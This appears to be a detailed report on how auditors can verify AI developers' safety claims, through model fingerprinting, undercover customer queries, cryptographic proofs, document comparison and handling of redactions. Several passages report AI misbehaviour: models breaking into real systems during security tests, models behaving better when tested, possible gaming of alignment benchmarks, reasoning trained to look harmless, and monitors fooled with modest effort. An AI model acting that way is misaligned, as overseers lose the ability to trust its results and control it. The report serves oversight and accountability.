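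A rerun tests only the model that the developer supplies, so the auditor also needs to know whether customers get the same one.

### Matching the audited model to the deployed one

Language models can be identified by patterns in their answers. When asked for random numbers, for example, each model picks its own set of numbers too often. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses such patterns to identify models from single-token answers. An auditor can ask the audited model and the public service the same questions many times and compare how often each answer comes up.

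*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tested a method of this kind on all 240 pairings in which one of 16 models posed as another. Each audit asked five questions 50 times each. The method distinguished every substitution from honest service, even within the same model family. In the hardest case, the average p-value was about 0.005, meaning that an honest service would rarely produce answers so different. *KBF* (2026) instead uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. Even wrong answers are useful if the model gives them consistently, because the auditor is checking for agreement rather than correctness.

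*One Token Is Enough* cites an earlier study in which a third of the services offering Llama models deviated from the reference weights. A deviation does not prove deceit, since a service may run a compressed version to save money.

Partial substitution is harder to detect. If a developer sends 2% of requests to another model, only about 5 of the auditor's 250 answers will come from it. *API-TAIL* (2026) proposes a method for this case, but the auditor needs the model's weights to use it, and a developer of a closed model is unlikely to hand them over. The paper also warns that a company can run the right model in a slightly different way from the auditor, which can look like substitution in a simple comparison.

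Most of these tests are designed to catch resellers and use the original developer's service as the reference. When the developer is the suspect, the auditor can only compare the model supplied for the audit with the one on sale. The two should be set up alike, since a version without safeguards will naturally answer differently. A match doesn't rule out small changes that affect safety, such as training the model to behave differently when it sees a particular phrase.

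Developers update their models often, so the auditor should repeat the comparison. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous automated monitoring of how a model's public interface behaves, because an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

### Asking questions as an ordinary customer

A model can pass every identity check and still behave better when it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. To detect this, an auditor can ask the same questions through the audit channel and through ordinary customer accounts that the developer can't link to the auditor, then compare the answers. This is the closest equivalent to the road tests that exposed Volkswagen's cheating.

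If the model refuses 95% of dangerous requests in the audit but only 90% of those from customers, the auditor would need to send about 430 requests through each channel for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Using varied wording and several accounts would make the requests harder to recognise, but the auditor should vary the wording in the same way in both channels, so that any difference comes from the channel.

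The method can fail if the company recognises the auditor's queries. Godinot and colleagues describe a 2025 Reuters report about Japanese regulators who searched Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. According to the report, Meta tracked the names and keywords that the regulators used, ran the same searches itself and deleted the scam advertisements it found, so the regulators saw fewer scams than the public did.

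An AI developer could do the same if the auditor reused a published set of test questions. It might also block an account that keeps asking about weapons, which would reveal something about its safeguards but end the test. Brundage and colleagues call for legal safe harbours to protect auditors who act in good faith, and the developer could agree in advance not to penalise test accounts, without being told which accounts they are. Auditors can't use customer accounts to test models that the company uses only internally, such as the one behind most of the agents in the July incident.

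### Proving that a model produced a score

Cryptographic proofs could let an auditor confirm a test score without rerunning the test or seeing the model's weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for doing this.

1. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights.
2. It runs the test and produces a proof that a model with that hash gave each answer.
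3. It combines the proofs into a statement of the overall score, which anyone can check.
4. Later, an auditor picks an answer that the public service gave and challenges the developer to prove that the same model produced it.

As with sampled logs, about 300 random challenges would probably expose a developer that used a different model for 1% of its answers.

The main obstacle has been the time it takes to compute a proof. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds to prove one token from a language model with 250,000 parameters. *DiFR* (2025) cites a later system that took 2,646 seconds a token for a model with 7 billion. Two systems released in November 2026 are far faster. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one chip. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for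 MoE models* (2026), Anthropic's FlashProve handled about 110 tokens a second for a model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token.

| System | Model size (parameters) | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 | 2,781 |
| System cited in *DiFR*, 2025 | 7 billion | 2,646 |
| Liang and colleagues, 2026 | 13 billion | 0.26 |
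| Solberg, 2026 | 32 billion | 0.02 |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400 billion (17 billion active) | 0.01 |

The figures come from different hardware and settings, and Liang and colleagues time only the main operations, so the table shows the trend but does not reliably rank the systems. With Sable, proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and with FlashProve it uses 72 to 94 times as much chip time. That is too much for every customer request but affordable for an audit. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so proving a test of 1,000 such requests would cost about $64.

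The newest systems still have important gaps. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default it checks only one token of each reply. It also accepts shortened replies, so a developer could remove a harmful ending. FlashProve's tests covered 1,024 tokens at a time and Sable's up to 16,384, while a single transcript from an AI agent can run to millions.

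Both systems also generate proofs for an integer version of the model, because the rounding in ordinary AI arithmetic varies from run to run. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched the top choices of FlashProve's integer model at every token. A developer would have to serve the integer version to customers or accept looser checks that prove less. Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services.

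Methods that need less computation offer weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to all the intermediate values of a run, then reveals only those along selected paths through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 388 seconds to generate a full proof with an older system. An auditor could use the faster method routinely and ask for full proofs of a few answers.

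Even a perfect proof shows only which model gave an answer. The developer can give a valid proof of a good score even if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them. The auditor could therefore collect answers through ordinary customer accounts, check whether they are as safe as those in the audit, and choose which of them the developer must prove came from the audited model.

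## How does an auditor compare what a company publishes with its internal documents?

A developer can keep complete records, give the auditor the right model and still describe its results too favourably in public. Most people who rely on the developer's safety claims read only the system card or a published risk report, so the auditor has to check whether those documents match what the company knew. Brundage and colleagues call for a structured comparison but don't explain how to do one. METR probably comes closest in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and a small team could build a workable procedure from METR's methods and ordinary audit practice.

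Suppose a system card contains the sentence "The model showed no significant uplift in our tests." Uplift is how much better people do with the model than without it. The company ran five tests, each on a different part of a biology project. Each test compared 40 novices who used the model with 40 who used only the internet.

| Part of the work | Succeeded with the internet only | Succeeded with the model |
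|---|---|---|
| Gathering background facts | 31 of 40 | 33 of 40 |
| Choosing equipment | 22 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Writing a lab plan | 12 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Correcting a failed experiment | 6 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| Interpreting results | 18 of 40 | 19 of 40 |

Four of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. But if the model made no difference to correcting a failed experiment, a gap as large as the one in that test would appear only about 1% of the time.

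### Splitting the document into claims

The team first settles which version of the card it is checking, because companies revise these documents after publication. It then breaks the text into claims small enough for a single piece of evidence to prove wrong. The sentence about uplift contains at least four:

- The company tested the model that it released.
- "Our tests" means all the tests of this kind that the company ran.
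- None of the tests found a statistically significant uplift.
- The tests could have detected an uplift large enough to matter.

Only the claim about significance appears in so many words. Readers will assume the rest, so the team has to check those claims too.

In 2025, METR similarly divided an Anthropic risk report into 16 claims. It rated most of them on how well Anthropic had presented the evidence and how well the reasoning held up, and stated for each whether it agreed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is easier to divide this way because its section on misaligned models consists largely of eight numbered claims, some with subclaims.

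Numbering a claim does not make it checkable, though. One of the eight is that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. An auditor can examine the tests behind that judgement, but no internal document could show whether it is true. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify. She adds that training may have taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report, and links to a post by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. If she is right, an auditor may confirm every number in an alignment assessment and still have little reason to accept its conclusion.

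Claims about a company's own conduct, such as a claim that it tests every model before release, are easier to settle. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which examine whether a company follows its safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework is good enough. Comparing documents works well for judging compliance but leaves much of the question of adequacy unanswered.

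### Asking for the internal documents

For each claim, the team asks for every relevant internal document, including test plans, result files, slides from the release meeting, messages about the results and drafts of the card. It should also ask how the company searched for these documents and check the answer against an independent source. In the example, the slides list four tests, but the job scheduler shows a fifth, on correcting a failed experiment. The team finds the results of that test in a researcher's folder.

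Sometimes a request leads the company to find something it had missed. On July 30, 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. The July statement had accurately reported what the search found. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

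### Marking each claim

Two reviewers then compare each claim with the evidence, without seeing each other's work, and give the claim one of five marks. To illustrate all five, suppose the card also states that outside experts reviewed the results.

| Mark | When to use it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The internal evidence agrees with the claim | The scheduler shows that the company tested the released version |
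| Contradicted | The internal evidence shows that the claim is false | One test did find a significant uplift |
| Missing a qualification | The claim is true but omits something readers need | The tests could detect only a very large uplift |
| Drawn from a favourable subset | The claim fits the evidence chosen but not all of it | The release meeting saw four tests of five |
| Without evidence | The company can produce no record | Nobody can find the outside experts' review |

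The qualification about the size of the tests matters because readers can mistake "no significant uplift" for "no uplift". If the model had doubled the success rate from 15% to 30%, a test with 40 people in each group would have found a statistically significant difference only about 36% of the time. The four negative results are therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

Two independent reviewers can also estimate how many faulty claims they have both missed. If one finds 12 faulty claims in the card, the other finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists, they have found 14 between them. The method used earlier to estimate the number of missing safety tests gives a total of 12 × 10 / 8, or 15, so they have probably missed one. The true number may be higher, since both reviewers are likely to overlook the subtlest faults.

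### Materiality and the company's answer

The team next asks what depends on each faulty claim. If the company's policy requires stronger safeguards whenever a model gives novices significant uplift, the sentence in the card may have helped the company release the model without those safeguards, so the fault is plainly material. METR sorts its objections similarly, calling an issue minor if it is very unlikely to change a report's main conclusion, significant if it adds real uncertainty without changing that conclusion, and critical if it would probably change it.

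The company should then have a chance to reply in writing, with evidence. Here it might answer that running five tests can produce a striking result by luck. This is a fair point, because if the model never helped, the chance of at least one gap this large in five tests would be about 6%, just above the 5% threshold that researchers commonly use. The auditor can ask whether the company had planned to correct for multiple tests before it saw the results, and can request a larger rerun of the test. The auditor might also change the mark from "contradicted" to "missing a qualification", but readers of the card still needed to know about the result.

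A company's replies can change a review considerably. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. After Anthropic revised its report and answered questions, the published version listed 3 and 9, some of them new. Companies often know things that reviewers don't, so many of these changes were probably improvements. But a reviewer can also drop a sound objection after weeks of friendly discussion. An auditor should therefore keep the original marks and give a reason for each change.

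### Drafts and dates

The draft history can show how a mismatch arose. In the example, the system that stores the card's drafts holds these versions:

| Date | Event or wording |
|---|---|
| March 2 | The company records the positive result |
| March 4 | "In one of five tests, novices with the model succeeded nearly three times as often" |
| March 9 | "The model gave little uplift in most of our tests" |
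| March 12 | The company publishes "The model showed no significant uplift in our tests" |

Each draft gives the reader less information than the one before, which is called softening. The drafts drop the number of tests first, then the exception. Reviewers can look for the same signs elsewhere in the card, such as figures replaced by adjectives.

The dates show what the company knew when it published. The positive result arrived on March 2, so the writers could have included it, and the draft of March 4 shows that at least one of them did. If the result had arrived on March 20, the sentence would have been an honest summary of the four earlier tests, and the auditor would ask whether the company had corrected it since.

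This still doesn't prove deceit, because an editor may have shortened the sentence without understanding it, or a scientist may have persuaded the others that the result was a fluke. Comments attached to the edits often show who asked for a change and why, so the auditor should see the original file with its history instead of an exported copy. A later draft can also be more accurate than an earlier one, so the auditor should judge the published sentence against the evidence and use the drafts only to explain any mismatch.

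### Searching in reverse

The team also starts from the internal records and checks them against the card. It lists test results, incident reports and objections that staff raised before release, then looks in the public documents for all the serious ones and a random sample of the rest. In the example, the team finds a memo from a contractor who got past the model's safeguards by writing in another language. Reviewers checking only the card's claims would have missed this, because the card makes no claim about other languages.

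The reverse search also gives a rough measure of selective disclosure. Suppose the team lists 40 internal findings that are favourable to the company and 20 that are unfavourable, and the card mentions 30 of the favourable ones and 5 of the unfavourable ones. The company has then disclosed 75% of the favourable findings but only 25% of the unfavourable ones. There may be an innocent reason, since a finding about a weakness is more likely to contain details that would help an attacker, but the company should explain the difference. The reviewers need to sort the findings into favourable and unfavourable before they know which ones the company published, so that this knowledge doesn't influence the sorting.

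### What METR could check at Anthropic

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Anthropic's models was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published it with an outside assessment, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR had the full, unredacted report, a draft review by another Anthropic team, samples of data from earlier alignment tests, and written and spoken answers from staff.

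METR also asked Anthropic to confirm ten assumptions. One was that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look harmless, which mattered because Anthropic relied on that reasoning to spot bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but an auditor who accepted it would have repeated a mistake.

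METR tried to test the other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat, but by the time of publication METR had interviewed only one person, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies. This is weak evidence. If a fifth of the staff with relevant knowledge had known of a problem, an interviewee chosen at random from that staff would have had an 80% chance of not knowing about it, and volunteers are not a random sample.

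METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model than its predecessor, after allowing for better algorithms. It had to trust these figures, which helped to rule out a dramatic jump in ability. The figures and some details about the differences between models were, in METR's view, the only redacted material relevant to its assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, which was reasonable for models with limited abilities, but a developer determined to mislead the reviewers could probably have done so.

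### One sentence about a survey

A later dispute at Anthropic shows how a misleading sentence can get past a careful reviewer. Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. In an early 2026 risk report, it wrote that none of the 16 believed this.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) compared this sentence with Anthropic's system card. According to the card, three employees had first called it likely and two had thought it already possible. They gave negative answers only after Anthropic contacted them again. METR wrote that the sentence somewhat overstated the result and that the follow-up might have pressured them.

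When METR examined the same survey for another Anthropic risk report, it received more detail about the follow-ups and learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) proposed saying instead that one participant did not directly answer and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. METR had made the same mistake in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their answers. It had found the missing qualification by comparing two of Anthropic's documents, but it needed a fuller account of the follow-ups to discover that one participant hadn't answered.

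Other weaknesses in the survey were visible only in its text. The lowest option for the key question was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was zero would have given the same answer. A heading in the questionnaire also referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR found that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not establish that the risk was very low. It still accepted that the risk was very low, mainly because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research.

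In May, METR (2026) published its original review of this report alongside an updated one. The updated review left out the complaint about the missing answer because METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence. Readers can therefore see both the mistake and the correction. METR still saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it could not judge how much pressure they involved.

Later reviews differed in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, so they could find faults in its reasoning but not detect omitted test results. Two weeks later METR reviewed a different section of the same report with much more evidence, including extensive internal data. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's accompanying study at length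 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and reports about 15 interviews with key staff.

In that deeper assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two reviews covered different subjects, so access alone may not explain the disagreement.

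### What METR could check at four companies

In its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR used internal information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to answer its own question instead of checking each company's published claims. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small operations without human knowledge or permission but could not make them very hard to stop.

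METR tested the internal models, could read their unedited reasoning, and learned how each company monitored them. It wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve.

METR could test the models' abilities itself, and its evidence includes six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks. One of its researchers also spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring tools with modest effort. For much of the rest, METR had to rely on what the companies told it, including incidents they reported privately and statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Anthropic's corrected answer in 2025 had been about the same subject.

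METR also left out of the public report some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. Participants could leave the project without any public notice, so the report would probably look the same if a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn. A reader can use the report to judge the state of the industry but not to check a particular company's system card. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise covering August to October 2026.

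### Reporting standards that make gaps visible

Omissions are hard to notice when every company chooses its own format, and a fixed list of required items makes them easier to see. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) provides such a list for the tests that developers use to measure whether models could help with chemical or biological weapons. Three lead authors drafted it separately, combined their drafts and revised the result with expert reviewers. A system card gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

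*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three reports from leading developers to find where fuller reporting would most help readers and which recommendations companies might struggle to follow. This scoring requires only the published text, so a reader without internal access can use it to identify questions to ask the company.

*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that auditors make similar disclosures. An audit card would report who the auditors are, how the company chose and paid them, what access, time and money they had, and whether anyone reviewed their methods. Such a card would immediately show readers that METR's October 2026 review relied on a single internal document, while the November one drew on much more.

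Standards of this kind work best for tests that a company admits to running. In the example, requiring sample sizes would have exposed how small the four reported tests were, but the company could have filled in every line and still left out the fifth. The standard would also need to require a list of every test the company ran, including those it left out of its conclusions, and an auditor would have to check that list against the job scheduler's records.

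### When a mismatch breaks the law

Under SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, a misleading sentence in a system card can be illegal. The law forbids developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. Catastrophic risk roughly means the risk of a single incident that harms more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by one of these larger companies.

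The law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The positive test result could help show that the sentence about uplift was misleading, and the draft history could help show whether the company published it in good faith. An honest mistake about a survey would probably be exempt, particularly if the company corrected it quickly.

The penalty alone is a weak deterrent because it is small compared with what a large developer might gain from an early release. If hiding a problem were worth $50 million, as in the earlier example, a single $1 million penalty would make it unprofitable only if the chance of detection exceeded 98%. However, a company might have to pay for several violations at once, and the damage to its reputation could cost it far more.

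The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, so a claim that an auditor marks "without evidence" could expose the company to FTC action even if it later proves true. A claim on a sales page counts as a statement to consumers, but it is less clear whether the same claim in a technical document, such as a system card, does. The FTC usually ends a first case with an order and can seek penalties if the company later breaks it.

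In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). A subpoena can compel a company to hand over internal documents that an auditor relying on voluntary cooperation can only request, but it does not mean that either company deceived anyone.

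The prospect of a subpoena may also make the auditor's work harder, because staff who expect lawyers to read their drafts may write less down and settle the wording of a system card in conversation. If an auditor finds a full draft history for last year's card but only a finished file for this year's, they should ask the people who wrote this year's card what changed.

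## What should an auditor do when evidence is refused, redacted or only vouched for?

An auditor may know exactly which record is missing and still be unable to get it. Suppose the job scheduler shows that the developer ran the virus test, and the auditor asks for the results. The developer might refuse because the transcripts contain dangerous detail, so neither the auditor nor the reader learns what happened. It might show the auditor the results but remove them from the published report, so the auditor knows what happened but the reader doesn't. Or it might withhold the transcripts and confirm in writing that the model gave no useful help, so both the auditor and the reader depend on the developer's word.

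### How financial auditors report missing evidence

Financial auditing standards cover missing evidence. ISA 705, the international standard, and AS 3105, its American counterpart for listed companies, give auditors similar choices of opinion. The right choice depends on whether the auditor has found an error or lacks evidence, and on how much of the accounts the error or gap affects.

| | Affects one part of the accounts | Affects the accounts as a whole |
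|---|---|---|
| The evidence shows a material error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The evidence is missing, and there could be a material error | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts "except for" a named matter. An adverse opinion means the accounts are wrong. A disclaimer means the auditor could not form an opinion.

An AI auditor could follow the same scheme. If the developer provides records of eleven safety tests but withholds the twelfth, the auditor could accept the developer's claims except those that depend on the missing test. If the developer withholds all its training logs, the auditor should decline to give an opinion on whether it trained an undisclosed model. A single missing record can also justify a disclaimer, because ISA 705 treats a gap confined to one item as pervasive if that item could represent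 a substantial part of the whole. A missing virus test, for example, could cover most of what matters about a model's biological risk.

The international standard also sets out what to do when the company itself causes the gap:

1. The auditor asks management to lift the restriction.
2. If management refuses, the auditor tells the board and looks for other evidence of the same fact.
3. If there is no other evidence, the auditor qualifies the opinion or, when the gap is pervasive, withdraws from the audit where the law allows it. An auditor who can't withdraw disclaims.

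An auditor who can see before starting that a restriction will lead to a disclaimer should normally turn the work down.

These responses have force because other people act on them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission does not accept a listed company's annual accounts if the auditor disclaims an opinion or qualifies it for lack of evidence. When an auditor resigns, the company must announce it within four business days and disclose any recent disagreement about the scope of the audit. AI developers face no comparable consequence. If an evaluator withdraws, it loses its access, and the public may never learn that it left.

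### Does a refusal justify assuming the worst?

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors "make adverse inferences" from an unjustified refusal, and they cite ISA 705 and AS 3105 as established practice. They do not define the term, and if it means presuming that the missing evidence is damaging, neither standard supports the proposal. An auditor needs evidence of a material error to give an adverse opinion. A refusal leads to a qualified opinion, a disclaimer or a withdrawal, none of which is a judgement about what the missing record contains.

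The standards do let a refusal count against the company in other ways. An auditor should consider whether the refusal raises the risk of fraud and whether to continue the audit. If managers refuse to sign the standard statement that they have provided all relevant information, the auditor will ordinarily disclaim an opinion or resign, because that refusal casts doubt on everything else the managers have supplied.

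Courts and anti-doping authorities can go further. A US federal judge may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of them. Under anti-doping rules, an athlete who refuses a test without a compelling reason commits a violation, whatever the sample would have shown. In both systems, someone with legal or contractual authority decides whether the excuse is good enough, and an AI auditor in a voluntary audit has no such authority.

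An auditor can still revise a private estimate after a refusal, and the size of the revision depends on how often honest companies refuse too. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer is hiding a serious problem. Developers with something to hide refuse a certain request 60% of the time, and honest ones refuse it 20% of the time to protect trade secrets. After a refusal, the probability of a hidden problem is

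(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 25%

The auditor can make a refusal more informative by removing the innocent reasons for it, for example by offering to read the record on the developer's premises, under supervision and without taking notes. If only 5% of honest developers would refuse that offer, and dishonest ones refuse as often as before, the probability of a hidden problem rises to 57%. That is still too weak a basis for a published accusation.

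The auditor and the developer should agree before the audit who has to prove what. If the policy is to release a model only after showing that it gives novices no significant help with biological weapons, a developer that withholds the test results has not met its own condition. The auditor can then report that the claim is unsupported and that the release did not follow the policy, without guessing what the test showed.

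### How to tell readers about a gap

In the redaction summary statement that opens its report on four companies, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. A reader can infer that METR saw the removed material and thought its conclusions would stand without it. The statement doesn't cover anything the companies kept from METR. It also depends on METR's view of what is important, and a reader with a different question might disagree.

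Such statements are most useful when an auditor includes one in every report. Readers will then notice if it disappears or its wording weakens, even when the auditor can't explain why. The auditor can also mark where each redaction falls and give the general reason for it. Under California's SB 53, developers who redact the safety documents they are required to publish must already describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years.

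An auditor should list the questions it could not assess, because otherwise a reader may take "we found no evidence of sabotage" to mean that the auditor looked everywhere. The list is much more informative if the auditor publishes its planned questions at the start, since otherwise a question can be dropped from both the plan and the report. The list should also give the reason for each gap, because a lack of time and a refusal mean different things. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, disclosed that it had received four business days with OpenAI's Astra model instead of the agreed five. According to NPR, SecureBio noted that AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluators, describes 20 as often necessary. These disclosures suggest that SecureBio may have missed abilities that take longer to bring out, but they give no reason to suspect that OpenAI hid a particular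 result.

An auditor who can't publish everything can give the full report to someone with authority over the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators should receive it, while the public gets a summary and the auditor's confirmation that the summary is fair. Readers can then infer that the people in charge know about the problems, but not that they have acted on them. The full report is also a dated record, so if the company later makes a public claim that the report contradicts, its directors will find it hard to claim they didn't know. A regulator is a more useful recipient than a board because it can act against the company's wishes.

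Disputed redactions need a neutral reviewer, since the company has an interest in removing too much and the auditor may underestimate the commercial harm of disclosure. Brundage and colleagues recommend arbitration or, once one exists, a body that sets standards for AI auditors. In American courts, judges settle similar disputes by reading the secret documents in private. A reviewer of an AI audit could do the same, and ask whether each redaction protects a real secret and whether a shorter one would be enough. The reviewer could then publish the number of disputes and their outcomes. If the reviewer upheld most of the company's redactions, readers could have more confidence in those that remained.

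### Facts that the company only vouches for

An attestation lets an auditor publish a claim about evidence it has not seen. In the July investigation, OpenAI attested that the investigators were missing no critical steps from the first ten days. Financial auditors also collect written statements from managers, but under the international standard these are never sufficient evidence on their own. Misleading statements also carry a legal risk, because it is illegal for the officers of a listed American company to mislead its auditor. Whether SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers private assurances to an evaluator is untested.

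An attestation is more useful if it is specific. "We are not aware of any undisclosed tests" could come from someone who never asked. It would be better for a named person to state that on a given date they searched the scheduler's records for the past year, using listed search terms, and found five tests. The auditor could check some of those details, and a false statement would be harder to excuse as a misunderstanding.

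Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that tests whether models scheme against their developers, has accepted a stricter use of attestations in its work inside OpenAI. According to Apollo's summary of the terms, quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, Apollo may publish information based on conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose this and explain how it limits the conclusions.

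Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a team switched off a monitoring tool for a week in October. Apollo can look for the gap in the tool's logs and, if it finds one, publish the finding on its own authority, subject to redaction. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined an attestation, but the published summary leaves unclear whether Apollo could mention the monitoring tool. Readers may learn only that OpenAI would not confirm something.

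There is a reasonable case for the rule, because employees can be wrong, may know only part of a story, and may mention a trade secret in passing. An auditor should want corroboration before publishing a serious claim anyway. But when an employee's account is the only evidence, which is most likely when somebody has removed the written records, the company decides whether the public hears it. Requesting an attestation can also expose the employee who talked if only a few people knew about the October gap.

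An auditor can reduce that last risk by regularly sending the company a long list of standard questions that includes the sensitive one. If the list always asks whether any monitoring tool was off for more than a day, the company can't tell from the question whether someone tipped off the auditor. A refusal to answer one question out of forty would also stand out.

### The negotiations of autumn 2026

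Until recently, developers controlled much of what outside evaluators published. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI answered that it had the final say on which evaluators' findings went into its system cards, and that evaluators needed its approval to publish pre-release results. METR (2026) disclosed in its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the post.

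After the attack on Hugging Face, company leaders promised outside evaluators more access and independence. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. That month, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge of outside review. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it doesn't specify how the reviews should work.

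Reuters reported in October that the companies had been less generous in private negotiations. According to two people familiar with the talks, both were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, though by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved past this demand. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over the full text of reports, but that it redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

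On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that they support its commitments under the accord. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) describes who pays.

| Assessor | Task | Payment | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Paid by OpenAI | Only agreed models, periods and questions |
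| Goodfire | Examining models' inner workings during training | Paid by OpenAI | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unpaid, but may take computing credits | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Unpaid, but OpenAI covers computing | No published results on internal-only models |

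METR expected to carry out a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but the two had not settled its scope.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the most detailed terms. Six Apollo staff were to work inside OpenAI for four months on four questions: whether training encourages models to subvert their safeguards, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish one report on the first question and another on the other three, and each will list what Apollo could not assess.

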